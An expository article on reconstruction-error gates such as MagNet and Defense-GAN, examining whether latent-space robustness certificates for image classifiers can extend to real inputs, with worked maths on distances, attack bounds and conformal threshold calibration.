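# Reconstruction-error gates: can they extend generator-based robustness guarantees to real inputs?

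## What a latent-space certificate covers, and why a real input may fall outside it

A reconstruction-error gate is a filter in front of an image classifier that compares each incoming image with the closest image a generative neural network can produce, and rejects the input if the two differ by more than a set amount. Early gates of this kind, such as MagNet and Defense-GAN, were defences against images that an attacker had altered. Verification tools can prove that a classifier gives the required answer on every image a generator produces from a chosen set of inputs, and a gate could in principle extend such a proof to the real photographs the classifier receives in use. Whether it can do so depends first on what the proof covers.

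### Classifiers, adversarial examples and norms

A classifier f is a neural network that takes an image and returns a label, such as "sneaker" or "sandal". The image is a list of numbers, one per pixel, or three per pixel if the image is in colour. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately changed, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that f returns a wrong label.

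A norm measures how large such a change is. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel. The L∞ norm is the largest change in any single pixel. The two can give very different values for the same change. In a 28 × 28 greyscale image with pixel values from 0 to 1, shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 is a change of 0.1 in L∞ but 2.8 in L2, while turning one pixel from black to white is a change of 1 in both.

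Most robustness proofs concern a small ball around one image. The verifier fixes an image x and a perturbation budget ε, and tries to prove that f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ with norm at most ε. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, objected that such a proof bounds the effect of tiny changes to fixed images but does not show which images the network handles correctly in general. It also does not cover visible changes such as a turn of the head, which changes many pixels by a lot. A ball wide enough to contain the turned head also contains a vast number of images that are mostly noise.

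### Generators, latent codes and the range

A generator, written G, is another way to describe a set of images. It is a network that turns a short vector of numbers, the latent code z, into an image. The two most important kinds come from generative adversarial networks (GANs) and autoencoders. In a GAN, the generator learns to fool a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from the code and serves as G. The variational autoencoder (VAE) adds a training penalty that pushes the codes towards a known distribution, usually a bell curve in each coordinate, so that codes drawn at random from it also decode to plausible images. *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (Toledo, Shriver and colleagues, 2021) describes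 the usual trade-off: GANs produce sharper images than VAEs but miss more of the variety in the data.

The range of G is the set of all images it can produce. If G turns a two-number code into a 784-pixel image, its range is a two-dimensional sheet, folded and creased, inside a 784-dimensional space. The sheet contains infinitely many images but has no volume, so adding a little random sensor noise to an image on it will, with probability one, move the image off the sheet.

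### How a verifier proves a statement about infinitely many images

A latent-space certificate is a proof of the statement

for all z in Z, f(G(z)) = y

where Z, the certified set, is a set of latent codes and y is the required output. To prove it, the verifier joins the two networks end to end, so that the output of G is the input of f, and treats the result as one network from codes to labels. It then pushes the whole set Z through this network layer by layer. After each layer it keeps a description of a set that contains every value the layer could have produced. If the set that comes out at the end lies wholly where the label is y, the statement holds for every code in Z. The method is sound, meaning that it never proves anything false, because each description may be too large but never too small.

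If the description is too large, the verifier can fail to prove something true. In a toy case, the code is a single number z between 0 and 1, G produces the two-pixel image (z, 1 − z), and f answers "yes" when the pixels add up to more than 0.5. The sum is always 1, so f always answers "yes". The simplest verifier tracks a separate interval for each pixel. Each pixel lies between 0 and 1, so the verifier can only bound the sum between 0 and 2, which isn't enough to prove that f always answers "yes". The separate intervals don't record that one pixel rises as the other falls. If the range of codes is split into four equal intervals and the verifier runs on each, it bounds the sum between 0.75 and 1.25 every time, which is enough for the proof. Modern verifiers use tighter descriptions than intervals, and many also split the problem in this way, but greater precision still takes more computation.

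*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that generators usually end in an S-shaped function such as the sigmoid. This complicates verification, because most of the literature assumes piecewise-linear networks. The best tools now handle both kinds of network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranked the verifier α,β-CROWN first. It accepts sigmoids, convolutions and transformers. The competition's benchmarks still include a generator joined to a second network.

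Some certificates are statistical. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) adds random Gaussian noise to the code and obtains a radius within which no shift of the code changes the answer. The guarantee applies to a smoothed version of the classifier, not to f itself. The smoothed version in effect takes a vote over many noisy copies of the code.

### Certified sets: a path, a direction, a box

ApproxLine, an early system for certificates of this kind, takes Z to be a line segment. In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) encoded a photograph of a face and its mirror image, and joined the two codes with a straight line. Points along the line decode to the same head at intermediate angles. They asked whether the output of an attribute detector, a network that predicts 40 features such as "bald" or "young", stays the same along the whole line.

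Standard verifiers fail on this problem because they enclose the generated images in a convex set. Any convex set that contains both end images also contains their pixel-by-pixel average, which resembles no face. ApproxLine instead follows the path itself. Most layers in these networks apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so bends a straight segment wherever a value crosses zero. ApproxLine cuts the segment at each bend and carries the straight pieces forward exactly. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth, so it also replaces each run of short neighbouring pieces with a box that contains them, which keeps the computation manageable and the method sound. On a decoder and detector with nearly 100,000 neurons together, it proved in 2020 that 32 of the 40 attributes stayed the same over the entire turn of the head. When the path added a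 moustache to a face instead, it proved that 30 attributes stayed the same. For "no beard", which did change, it showed that the detector kept its answer on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the path. *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021), a revised version of the work, renamed the verifier GenProve.

GCert also certifies segments, but it starts from one image and moves its code in a direction that represents a chosen change, such as a rotation. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023), which introduced the system, includes a lemma on when certification through a generator is sound and complete. A complete method proves every true statement. Suppose the changed versions of an image are exactly the images G(z + t·v), where v is the direction and t runs from 0 to some limit. Then a proof for every code on the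 segment is a proof for every changed version, and any code on which f fails decodes to a changed version on which f fails. This requires a latent space in which each direction alters only one property and a gradual move in the code gives a gradual change in the image. Most certification research up to 2023 had dealt with changes to single pixels or with a few geometric and blurring operations. GCert represents a wide range of changes to an image's content in the same way, as directions in the latent space.

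The lemma assumes there is a code z = G⁻¹(x) from which G reproduces the input x exactly. For a new photograph and an ordinary GAN or decoder, there is usually no such code. Only special designs, such as invertible encoders and flow models, provide one by construction. The paper also includes a caveat about out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data the generator learned from.

DFV, the system of Toledo and colleagues, covers much more of the latent space at once. A verifier that searches all possible pixel values will report failures that nobody needs to fix, on images that look like static. To avoid this, DFV puts a trained decoder in front of the classifier as extra layers, so the verifier searches only images the decoder can produce. The certified set is a box in which each coordinate of the latent code runs from −c to c.

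Toledo and colleagues tried this on a small classifier of clothing images with 20 properties, for example that any image the network labels a sneaker must score higher as a sandal than as a shirt. Without the decoder, none of three verifiers proved any of the properties. With it, a verifier called nnenum proved 25 problems, which must include repeats because each property was run five times. The comparison is imperfect because nnenum had stopped with a floating-point error on many of the problems without the decoder. Still, some of the properties are false by design when all possible pixel values are allowed, so proofs were possible only with the restriction to generated images.

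### From generated images to real ones

The guarantees in all three systems are statements about every latent code in a specified set. They don't cover the camera images that a deployed classifier receives, unless the decoder can produce those images exactly from such codes. In ApproxLine's example, the path from one face to its mirror image starts and ends at the decoder's reconstructions of the two photographs, and the photographs themselves are not on it. DFV's 25 proofs use a decoder with a two-number code and a single hidden layer of 24 neurons, small enough for every verifier to process. Very few real photographs of shoes can lie exactly on the two-dimensional surface of images that such a decoder can produce. Toledo and colleagues recognised this, and wrote that further studies would have to guarantee that the generator is a faithful model of the inputs.

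Others were equally open about it. Serrano and colleagues, who verified a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marker, called their result correctness "modulo the learned decoder". Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, proved that a controller keeps a taxiing aircraft on the runway for every image their GAN can generate. They expected that the GAN would not reproduce even its own training images exactly, although these had only 8 × 16 pixels. So they computed, for each training image, the L2 distance to the nearest image the generator could produce for the same aircraft position. The same idea, with the search extended to all codes, gives the exact distance of an input from the range:

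d(x) = the minimum over all codes z of ‖x − G(z)‖

The gap is easy to overlook in a proof. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) presents SEVIN, a more recent system for verifying driving controllers. Its main theorem equates the controller's minimum output over a set of decoded images with the minimum of the joined network over the corresponding codes, which is true almost by definition. The text after the proof then restates the result for the recorded camera images instead of the decoded ones. This step relies on a separate assumption that the controller's output on a reconstruction stays within a small ε of its output on the original. Here ε bounds a change in output and is not a perturbation budget. The stated aim is an ε of about 1% of the output. The change can be measured on test images,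 but that doesn't prove the bound will hold for a new image.

A generator can also produce images that no camera would. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) compares a GAN that takes random numbers as part of its input with an image model that takes none. The random numbers changed the background in ways unrelated to the task, and the proved bounds on the controller's behaviour were 1.9 to 69 times wider with the GAN. These extra images leave a certificate sound but make it weaker or harder to obtain. Real images that the generator cannot produce are a more serious problem, because the certificate does not cover them.

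### Three questions about a real input

A certificate can support a claim about an input x only if x is near the generator's range. If d(x) is large, no generated image closely resembles x, so a proof about generated images has no evident bearing on x.

A real input x can be near the generator's range and still have no certificate, because the certificate covers only the codes in Z, and the generated image closest to x may come from a code outside that set. Serrano and colleagues divided their space of car positions into 400 cells and obtained proofs for 218 of them, or 55%. An image from any other cell has no certificate, however well the decoder reproduces it. SEVIN builds its certified sets from sampled codes within two standard deviations of a mean and then enlarges them slightly, so unusual but genuine images can fall outside. DFV's experiment used a box with c = 3 and a two-number code,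 which holds about 99.5% of codes drawn from the normal distribution. With a hundred numbers in the code, a box with the same c would hold only about 76%. These are shares of random codes, and the share of real images may be quite different.

A certificate can also establish that f returns y throughout Z when y is the wrong label for x. This can happen because the proof covers only consistency. ApproxLine measures consistency along a path against the detector's own output at the first code, so a detector that makes the same error along the whole path counts as perfectly consistent. SEVIN has a related weakness. It labels a whole region of codes with the control action that its sampled codes share, and argues that every code in between should have the same label because the decoder is continuous. Continuity does not imply this, since the decoder might generate a straight road halfway between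 two left turns. The label can also be wrong because of x itself. The generated image nearest to a carelessly written 4 may be a 9, with a code well inside Z and a valid proof that f classifies it as a 9.

### What the gate adds

A gate tests whether an input x is close to the range of the generator G. A search or an encoder produces a code z*, and the gate accepts x if the reconstruction error ‖x − G(z*)‖ is at most a threshold τ, and rejects it otherwise. Because G(z*) is in the range, the error is never smaller than d(x), the distance from x to the range, so acceptance proves that x lies within τ of the range. Rejection doesn't prove that x is farther away than τ, because the search or encoder may have missed the best code.

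This test uses neither Z nor the label. A designer can add a check that z* lies in Z, which takes almost no extra work once z* is known, but no comparably easy check exists for the label.

The guarantee for an accepted input depends on which image the classifier f reads. In one design, the gate only decides whether to let x through, and f reads x itself. The certificate covers G(z*), which differs from x unless the reconstruction error is exactly zero, so a further argument is needed to show that f gives both images the same label. A certified margin would be enough, meaning a proof that f keeps its label on everything within distance τ of G(z*). In the other design, f reads the reconstruction. If z* is in Z, the certificate applies directly to the image f receives, and the output is y with no further argument about f. The open question is then whether the search finds the right reconstruction,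 since an attacker who controls x may be able to steer it towards a reconstruction of something else.

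## How the gate measures distance from the generator's range

To find the exact distance d(x), a gate would have to compare the input with every image the generator can produce. Practical gates instead find one good reconstruction and measure the distance to it. MagNet gets the reconstruction from a single pass through an autoencoder, while Defense-GAN and Invert-and-Classify search for it by gradient descent. All three appeared in 2017 and 2018 as defences against adversarial examples, without certificates, and attackers who knew how they worked later bypassed them. The measurements are still useful because part of what they establish doesn't depend on whether the defence held.

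### MagNet: one pass through an autoencoder

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, started from the common assumption that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a thin surface inside the space of all possible pixel values. They thought that a classifier fails on an adversarial example either because the example lies far from the manifold, where no label is right but the classifier has to give one anyway, or because it lies close to the manifold at a spot where the classifier generalises badly. MagNet uses detectors to reject distant inputs and a "reformer" to repair close ones.

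The basic detector is an autoencoder, AE, that has seen only clean images in training. For each input it computes the reconstruction error

E(x) = ‖x − AE(x)‖

and rejects x if the error exceeds a threshold, which Meng and Chen set from the errors on clean validation images. On MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 greyscale handwritten digits, they ran two such detectors with different norms. One used L2, and the other used L1, which adds up the absolute differences over all pixels. An error of 0.01 in every pixel comes to 7.84 in L1 but only 0.28 in L2, while a single pixel that is wrong by 1 counts as 1 in both. The L1 detector is therefore better placed to notice a faint change spread over the whole image, and the L2 detector gives more weight to a few large differences.

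Some adversarial examples have a small reconstruction error in any norm. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Meng and Chen added detectors that compare the classifier's outputs instead of the pixels. Let P be the list of class probabilities that f gives for x, and Q the list it gives for AE(x). The detector computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

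and KL(P‖M) is the sum over classes of P(i) log(P(i)/M(i)). The divergence is zero when the two lists agree and grows as they separate. A clean image and its reconstruction should look much the same to the classifier, so a large divergence suggests an attack.

In practice the classifier often gives one class nearly all the probability for both images, so the two lists hardly differ. Meng and Chen therefore divided the classifier's raw scores by a "temperature" T before turning them into probabilities. Suppose the raw scores for two classes are 20 and 8 for x, and 16 and 10 for AE(x). The first class then has a probability of 0.99999 in one list and 0.998 in the other, and the divergence is about 0.0008. With T = 10 the probabilities become 0.77 and 0.65, and the divergence rises to about 0.009. MagNet used one detector with T = 10 and another with T = 40. Neither detector measures distance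 from the range, since an input far from every generated image passes if f gives similar probabilities for the input and its reconstruction.

If every detector accepts x, MagNet's reformer sends the reconstruction AE(x) to the classifier f instead of x. MagNet therefore follows the design in which f classifies the reconstruction.

On MNIST, MagNet lowered accuracy on clean images only from 99.4% to 99.1%. It scored above 99% against nine of the ten attacks in the original test and 92.0% against the tenth. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 90.6% to 86.8%, and scores under attack ranged from 76.3% to 100%. These scores count either a rejection or a correct label as a success. The attackers knew the classifier but not the parameters of the defence, and some of the attacks were very weak. One changed each MNIST pixel by at most 0.005, and the classifier withstood it 96.8% of the time with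 no defence. Meng and Chen reported that an attack by Carlini and Wagner always succeeded when aimed at the reformer itself. They proposed choosing at random among eight autoencoders, which raised accuracy to about 80% as long as the attacker could not predict the choice.

MagNet's autoencoders also don't fit the idea of a "range" very well. One of the two MNIST networks compresses the 784 pixels only to 588 numbers. The other has no narrow layer, and its hidden layers hold about three numbers per pixel. The range of a decoder with that many inputs may fill a solid region of image space instead of a thin sheet. We would then learn little from finding that an image lies near the range, and a certificate for all of the decoder's codes would have to cover nearly as much as a certificate for all images.

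### Defense-GAN: gradient descent from several starts

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, did away with the encoder. They trained a GAN on clean images and then, for each input x, looked for the code that minimises the squared L2 error ‖G(z) − x‖². The search starts from a random code and repeats the step

z_new = z − s · ∇‖G(z) − x‖²

where ∇ is the gradient, which gives the direction in the latent space in which the error rises fastest, and s is a small step size. Each step moves the code a little way in the opposite direction. After L steps the search stops.

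The error has many local minima as a function of z, and gradient descent usually settles in one near its starting point, which may not be the lowest. Defense-GAN therefore runs the search from R random starts and keeps the code with the lowest error it finds, z*. The classifier then receives G(z*) as input instead of x.

In their main experiment on MNIST, Samangouei and colleagues used L = 200 and R = 10. They called the attacks white-box, meaning the attacker has full knowledge of the classifier and the defence. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by ε, here 0.3, in whichever direction increases the classifier's loss. RAND+FGSM takes a small random step first. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for a change with a small L2 norm that alters the predicted label. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy over four classifiers, which scored between 96.2% and 99.7%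 on clean images. "Adversarial training" means training the classifier on FGSM images.

| Attack | No defence | MagNet | Adversarial training | Defense-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2.2–33.1% | 8.2–19.1% | 6.0–78.6% | 95.6–98.9% |
| RAND+FGSM | 1.7–17.9% | 9.1–17.1% | 13.8–90.7% | 94.4–98.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 3.2–14.1% | 2.1–3.8% | 1.0–28.0% | 91.6–98.9% |

The results were weaker on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that are harder to handle. Classifiers that sorted the faces by gender kept between 74.7% and 82.1% accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack when Defense-GAN's search used only two random starts. Samangouei and colleagues attributed Defense-GAN's strength partly to this search. To attack the whole system by gradient descent, an attacker would have to trace the effect of each pixel through all L steps, which they expected to become impractical as L grew.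 This argument concerns the attacker's effort and gives no bound on what a successful attack could do.

Defense-GAN rejects inputs only if an optional gate is added, which flags x as an attack if ‖G(z*) − x‖² exceeds a threshold. Samangouei and colleagues evaluated the gate by varying the threshold and plotting the share of attacked images it caught against the share of clean images it flagged by mistake. Detection worked well when L and R were large, and R, the number of restarts, made a particularly big difference. When ε was very small, the gate could not catch attacks without also flagging many clean images. The attacked images came from running FGSM on a substitute classifier, with no attempt to keep the reconstruction error low.

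### Too many steps bring the noise back

A longer search helps the gate, because a smaller error gives a tighter bound on d(x) and fewer needless rejections. But Samangouei and colleagues found that too long a search can lower accuracy on attacked images when a classifier is given the reconstruction. With ten restarts and FGSM images from a substitute model at ε = 0.3, accuracy on attacked MNIST digits rose from 79.6% at 25 steps to 93.3% at 400, then fell to 90.8% at 1,600. Accuracy on clean digits kept rising, to 99.6%. They attribute the fall to the long search reproducing part of the adversarial noise as well as the digit. They saw no clear fall in the same experiment on Fashion-MNIST, which has clothing images in the same format.

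If the explanation is right, some of Defense-GAN's protection came from its imperfect search. Better hardware or a better optimiser would weaken that protection, so it is an awkward basis for a guarantee.

### Invert-and-Classify: rejection built in

Ilyas, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, arrived independently at nearly the same method, and they made the gate part of its definition. Invert-and-Classify has three steps:

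1. Search for a code z* by gradient descent on the distance ‖G(z) − x‖.
2. If ‖G(z*) − x‖ is at least η, their symbol for the threshold, reject x as "unnatural".
3. Otherwise, classify G(z*).

For digits, Ilyas and colleagues used the decoder of a variational autoencoder with a 20-number code, and for faces a GAN with a 128-number code. The search typically took more than 2,000 steps. On gender classification with CelebA, the defence lowered clean accuracy from 97% to 84%. Under FGSM, it raised accuracy from at most 1% to 82% at ε = 0.05 and 73% at ε = 0.2. Under three versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack, it raised accuracy from zero to between 65% and 77%. These attacks targeted the classifier without the defence. Ilyas and colleagues also tried to attack the complete system through its gradient steps, but failed.

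We can learn little about the gate from these figures. The pseudocode for the implementation leaves out step 2, and Ilyas and colleagues reported accuracies but no rejection rates.

In another experiment, they found failures that no gate could catch. They searched for pairs of codes whose images are almost identical but receive different labels. The face classifier gave different labels to 57% of the pairs that met their distance limit. The generator produced both images in each pair, so d(x) = 0 for both and no threshold would exclude them. A latent-space certificate is the right tool against this kind of failure, because it rules out a wrong label anywhere in the certified set.

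When Ilyas and colleagues fed the same pairs through the full system, the labels no longer differed sharply. They attributed this to the search, which returned codes slightly different from the originals, and wrote that they "would not hope to base its security on the noise". They also found that a search can run too long. They had no good generator for ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, so they adjusted the weights of an untrained network until its output resembled the input. With perturbations of 0.1 per pixel, running this process for more than 100 steps rebuilt the adversarial noise along with the photograph.

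### The limit theorem behind Defense-GAN

Samangouei and colleagues supported their method with a theorem that seems to promise near-perfect reconstructions. Kabkab, Samangouei and Chellappa (2018), in *Task-Aware Compressed Sensing with Generative Adversarial Networks*, had proved that, as the number of training steps t goes to infinity,

the average over x of min_z ‖G_t(z) − x‖ → 0

where G_t is the generator after t steps and x is a random image from the training distribution. In the notation used here, the average of d(x) tends to zero.

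A low average distance still allows some images to lie far from the range. If 999 of 1,000 images have distance zero and the other has distance 10, the average is only 0.01. The average limits only how common such images can be. An average of 0.02, for instance, implies that at most 1% of images lie 2.0 or more from the range. Even this limit applies only to images drawn at random from the training distribution, and an attacker does not draw images at random. The theorem also concerns the best code that exists, which the search may not find.

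The assumptions are demanding as well. Both networks must have enough capacity to represent the data, and the discriminator must reach its optimum after every update of the generator. Kabkab and colleagues acknowledged that this may be too strict in practice and might be numerically infeasible. The proof also assumes that the generator's output has a probability density over the whole of image space. This is impossible when the generator's code has fewer numbers than the image has pixels, because the generator's range then has no volume. Taken literally, the theorem doesn't apply to the short codes that Defense-GAN relies on.

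The distance can be far from zero for real generators. In *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017) used a decoder with a 20-number code and searched for its closest outputs to MNIST test digits. The average squared error was 0.005 per pixel, or 3.9 over 784 pixels, which is an L2 distance of about 2.0. For faces with 12,288 colour values, on a scale from −1 to 1, the average squared error was 0.020 per value, which is an L2 distance of about 16. These generators are old and small, and newer ones do better, but their distances are not zero either.

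### What a small error proves

Suppose the search returns a code z* and the error ‖x − G(z*)‖ is 1.2. Then there is a generated image within 1.2 of x, namely G(z*). Anyone can confirm this by running the generator once on z* and measuring the distance, with a small allowance for rounding in the computer's arithmetic. It makes no difference how the code was found. The search could be crude or full of bugs, or the attacker could have supplied the code, and the inequality

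d(x) ≤ ‖x − G(z*)‖

would still hold. The situation resembles factoring a large number, where finding the factors may be hard but checking them takes one multiplication. MagNet's error has the same property, because AE(x) is an output of its decoder.

The proof applies to the norm the gate uses to measure error. An L2 error of 1.2 limits the change in any single pixel to 1.2, which is no restriction when pixel values run from 0 to 1. A small L∞ error still allows a large L2 error, because it can occur in every pixel at once. A certified margin in one norm is therefore of limited use with a gate that measures error in another.

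Being near the range is also different from being near real data, which is what the designers of these defences had hoped to detect. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, showed this first for principal component analysis, a method that fits a flat sheet through the data. Let the columns of a matrix V be perpendicular directions of length one that span the sheet. The method reconstructs an input x, written as a row of numbers, as x V Vᵀ, the closest point on the sheet. Now take any point on the sheet, a = cVᵀ, where c is a list of coordinates. Since VᵀV is the identity matrix,

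a V Vᵀ = c Vᵀ V Vᵀ = c Vᵀ = a

so the reconstruction is perfect. Nothing in the calculation limits the size of c, and a can be as far from all the training data as one likes. If the data lie on the diagonal between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the point (1000, 1000) has zero error.

Bouman and Heskes found the same behaviour in non-linear autoencoders, on synthetic data and on real images. Pixel values have fixed limits, so an image cannot move infinitely far away as this point does, but an autoencoder can also reconstruct inputs that lie between two groups of training images and belong to neither. The conditions under which reconstruction error reliably indicates an anomaly are still insufficiently understood, according to *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026).

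This flaw is serious for detecting strange inputs but less damaging for a certificate. If z* lies in the certified set Z, the proof covers G(z*) however strange that image is, and a bounded Z excludes codes far from the ones seen in training. A bounded Z can still contain codes for images halfway between a 4 and a 9. The certificate then proves that f gives a particular label to an image with no clearly correct label.

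### What a large error leaves open

A large error may only mean that the search missed a much better code. When Samangouei and colleagues reconstructed clean MNIST digits using 100 search steps, the classifier labelled only 70.4% of them correctly with a single random start, but 99.7% with 20 starts. The digits and the generator were the same, so the exact distances from the generator's range were also the same, and the improvement came from the extra starts.

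Computational complexity gives a reason not to expect a search that always succeeds. *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* (2019) proves that deciding whether a given image lies exactly in the range of a network built from ReLU layers is NP-complete. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a generator. In the simplest version, each number in the code is 1 or −1, standing for "true" or "false", and each hidden unit corresponds to one condition of the puzzle. The unit can be built to output zero if the condition holds and a positive number if it fails, and the last layer adds up these outputs. Zero is then in the generator's range exactly when some assignment satisfies every condition. An algorithm that could always decide this quickly would also quickly solve a large class of problems for which no fast algorithm is known.

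Duman Keles and Hegde (2023), in *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models*, extended the result to the problem a gate has to solve, which is deciding whether any generated image lies within a given distance of x. They showed that the worst-case time for this in the L2 norm grows exponentially with the length of the code. The result depends on the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held assumption that puzzles of this kind have no substantially faster solution. Since 2 to the power of 20 is about a million and 2 to the power of 100 is about 10³⁰, a guarantee that may be practical to compute for a 20-number code could be impractical for a 100-number one.

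These results are about specially constructed networks, and trained generators may be much easier to search. Bora and colleagues tested this by running their search on images produced by the generator, whose true distance from the range is zero. The search recovered them almost perfectly, even from a modest number of random measurements of each image. They then assumed that the search works equally well on real images, which is plausible but hard to check because nobody knows a real photograph's exact distance from the range.

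To prove that x is far from the generator's range, a verifier would have to show that ‖x − G(z)‖ > τ for every code z. Like a latent-space certificate, this is a statement about all codes, and it would need a new proof for each rejected image. A gate doesn't need this proof because its guarantee covers only accepted inputs. Mistaken rejections therefore never make the guarantee false, even if the gate rejects every input and is useless. They do reduce availability, meaning that the system gives no answer where it could have given one.

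With random starts, the gate may reject an image on one attempt and accept it on the next, so an attacker may gain from submitting the same image many times. Each acceptance still comes with a valid proof that x is within τ of the range, regardless of earlier rejections.

### How fast the distance can change

An attacker who may change x by at most ε can change d(x) only by a limited amount. Let x′ be the altered image, with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. By the triangle inequality, the direct route from x′ to any generated image is no longer than the route through x:

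‖x′ − G(z)‖ ≤ ‖x′ − x‖ + ‖x − G(z)‖

Choose z to be the code whose image is closest to x. The right-hand side is then at most ε + d(x). The left-hand side is at least d(x′), because no generated image is closer to x′ than that. Hence d(x′) ≤ d(x) + ε. The same argument with x and x′ exchanged gives d(x) ≤ d(x′) + ε, and together

|d(x′) − d(x)| ≤ ε

This holds for every generator, trained well or badly, provided that the gate and the perturbation budget use the same norm.

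Suppose an image lies at an L2 distance of d(x) = 0.4 from the generator's range, the attacker has an L2 perturbation budget of ε = 1.5, and the gate rejects images whose distance exceeds τ = 2.0. After any permitted change, d(x′) is at most 0.4 + 1.5 = 1.9, so a gate that computed the exact distance would accept every image the attacker could make from x. Rejection would be possible only if the budget exceeded 1.6. For an image that starts at d(x) = 0.8, the upper limit is 2.3, so the gate might reject some altered versions, but only those more than 2.0 from the range.

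The distance of 1.9 is an upper limit, which a change of size 1.5 reaches only if it pushes the input directly away from the nearest generated image. That case is the easiest for a defender to detect, and most changes of this size produce a smaller distance. If the sheet is nearly flat around that image, a push along it leaves the distance at 0.4. Random noise of size 1.5 points mostly at right angles to both the sheet and the existing gap, so it gives a distance of about √(0.4² + 1.5²), or 1.55.

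This fits Samangouei and colleagues' detection curves. FGSM with ε = 0.3 can move an MNIST image by as much as 8.4 in L2, so the reconstruction error can rise well above that of clean digits. With a change of 0.01 per pixel, the limit is 0.28, and the attacked image must look almost as close to the range as the original. Improving the search or the generator's training cannot make a distance gate react strongly to a small perturbation. Protection against small changes has to come from something else, such as a certified margin around the reconstruction.

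The same bound doesn't hold for the measured error. If the search found a code z* with error 0.4 for x, that code has an error of at most 1.9 for x′, so an acceptable reconstruction of x′ exists. But the gate doesn't store z*, and its search for x′ may return a worse code with an error above 2.0. An autoencoder's reconstruction also changes with the input. If AE can magnify a change by a factor of up to K, the error can rise by as much as (1 + K)ε. With K = 2, the error in the example could reach 0.4 + 4.5 = 4.9, so the inequality no longer ensures that the gate accepts x′.

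## Choosing the threshold: which real inputs are accepted

Real images almost never lie exactly in the generator's range, so the threshold τ has to be larger than the reconstruction errors of ordinary clean images. Designers usually measure those errors on held-out images.

### Starting from a tolerated rejection rate

Meng and Chen set MagNet's thresholds by limiting the share of clean validation images each detector could reject. On MNIST, they allowed each detector to reject at most 0.1% of 5,000 images, or five images, and set the threshold to just meet this limit. On CIFAR-10, they allowed 0.5% for the detector that measures reconstruction error and 1% for each of the two that compare class probabilities, so together the three could reject at most 2.5%. Clean accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points, so rejections probably don't explain the whole loss. Presumably some clean images passed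 the detectors but were misclassified because the classifier was given their reconstructions instead of the originals.

A threshold set this way depends on the few validation images that reconstruct worst. A different set of 5,000 digits would have given a different threshold, so the 0.1% limit on the validation set may not hold for new images.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that turn scores on held-out data into a guarantee about new data, whatever the shape of the distribution. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes a version for detecting outliers, which fits a reconstruction-error gate directly:

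1. Set aside n clean images that played no part in training the generator or tuning the search.
2. Run the gate's search on each of them and record the reconstruction error.
3. Sort the errors and set τ to the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the target rejection rate.

With n = 999 and a target of 1%, k is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990. The threshold is the 990th smallest calibration error, and nine calibration errors lie above it. Nothing distinguishes a new image from the same source from the 999 calibration images, so its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 errors. The gate rejects the new image only if its error is among the ten largest, which has a probability of 10/1,000, or 1%. Ties can only make rejection less likely.

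MagNet's rule comes close to this. With 5,000 validation images and five rejections, the threshold is the 4,995th smallest error, and a new image's error would exceed it with probability 6/5,001, or 0.12%. The conformal formula gives the 4,996th. The correction matters more for small samples. With fewer than 99 calibration images, no finite threshold can guarantee a 1% rejection rate, because even the largest error in the sample is too low a threshold.

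The argument doesn't depend on how good the generator or the search is. Conformal calibration works with any score function, as *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) restates. A crude search raises the errors of calibration images and new images alike, so τ is larger but the rejection rate stays on target. But the gate must run the same search in use as in calibration. If an engineer later cuts the number of restarts to save time, errors will rise and the gate will reject more clean images than planned.

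### One calibration set may be unlucky

The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn, and the designer has only one. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that someone with an "unlucky" set can get invalid results again and again. The long-run acceptance rate for one fixed set follows a known distribution, the Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. This assumes that ties between errors are negligible. For 999 calibration errors it gives:

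| Target rejection rate | Threshold | Calibration errors above it | Actual rejection rate for the middle 90% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900th smallest | 99 | 8.5–11.6% |
| 1% | 990th smallest | 9 | 0.5–1.6% |
| 0.1% | largest | 0 | 0.005–0.3% |

With the 1% target, the actual false-alarm rate exceeds 1% for about 46% of calibration sets. A designer who wants to be at least 95% sure of staying below 1% can set the threshold at the 995th smallest error, which leaves four above it. Bates and colleagues also derive a bound on the false-alarm rate that holds for all thresholds at once, so a designer can compare several thresholds on the same data before choosing one.

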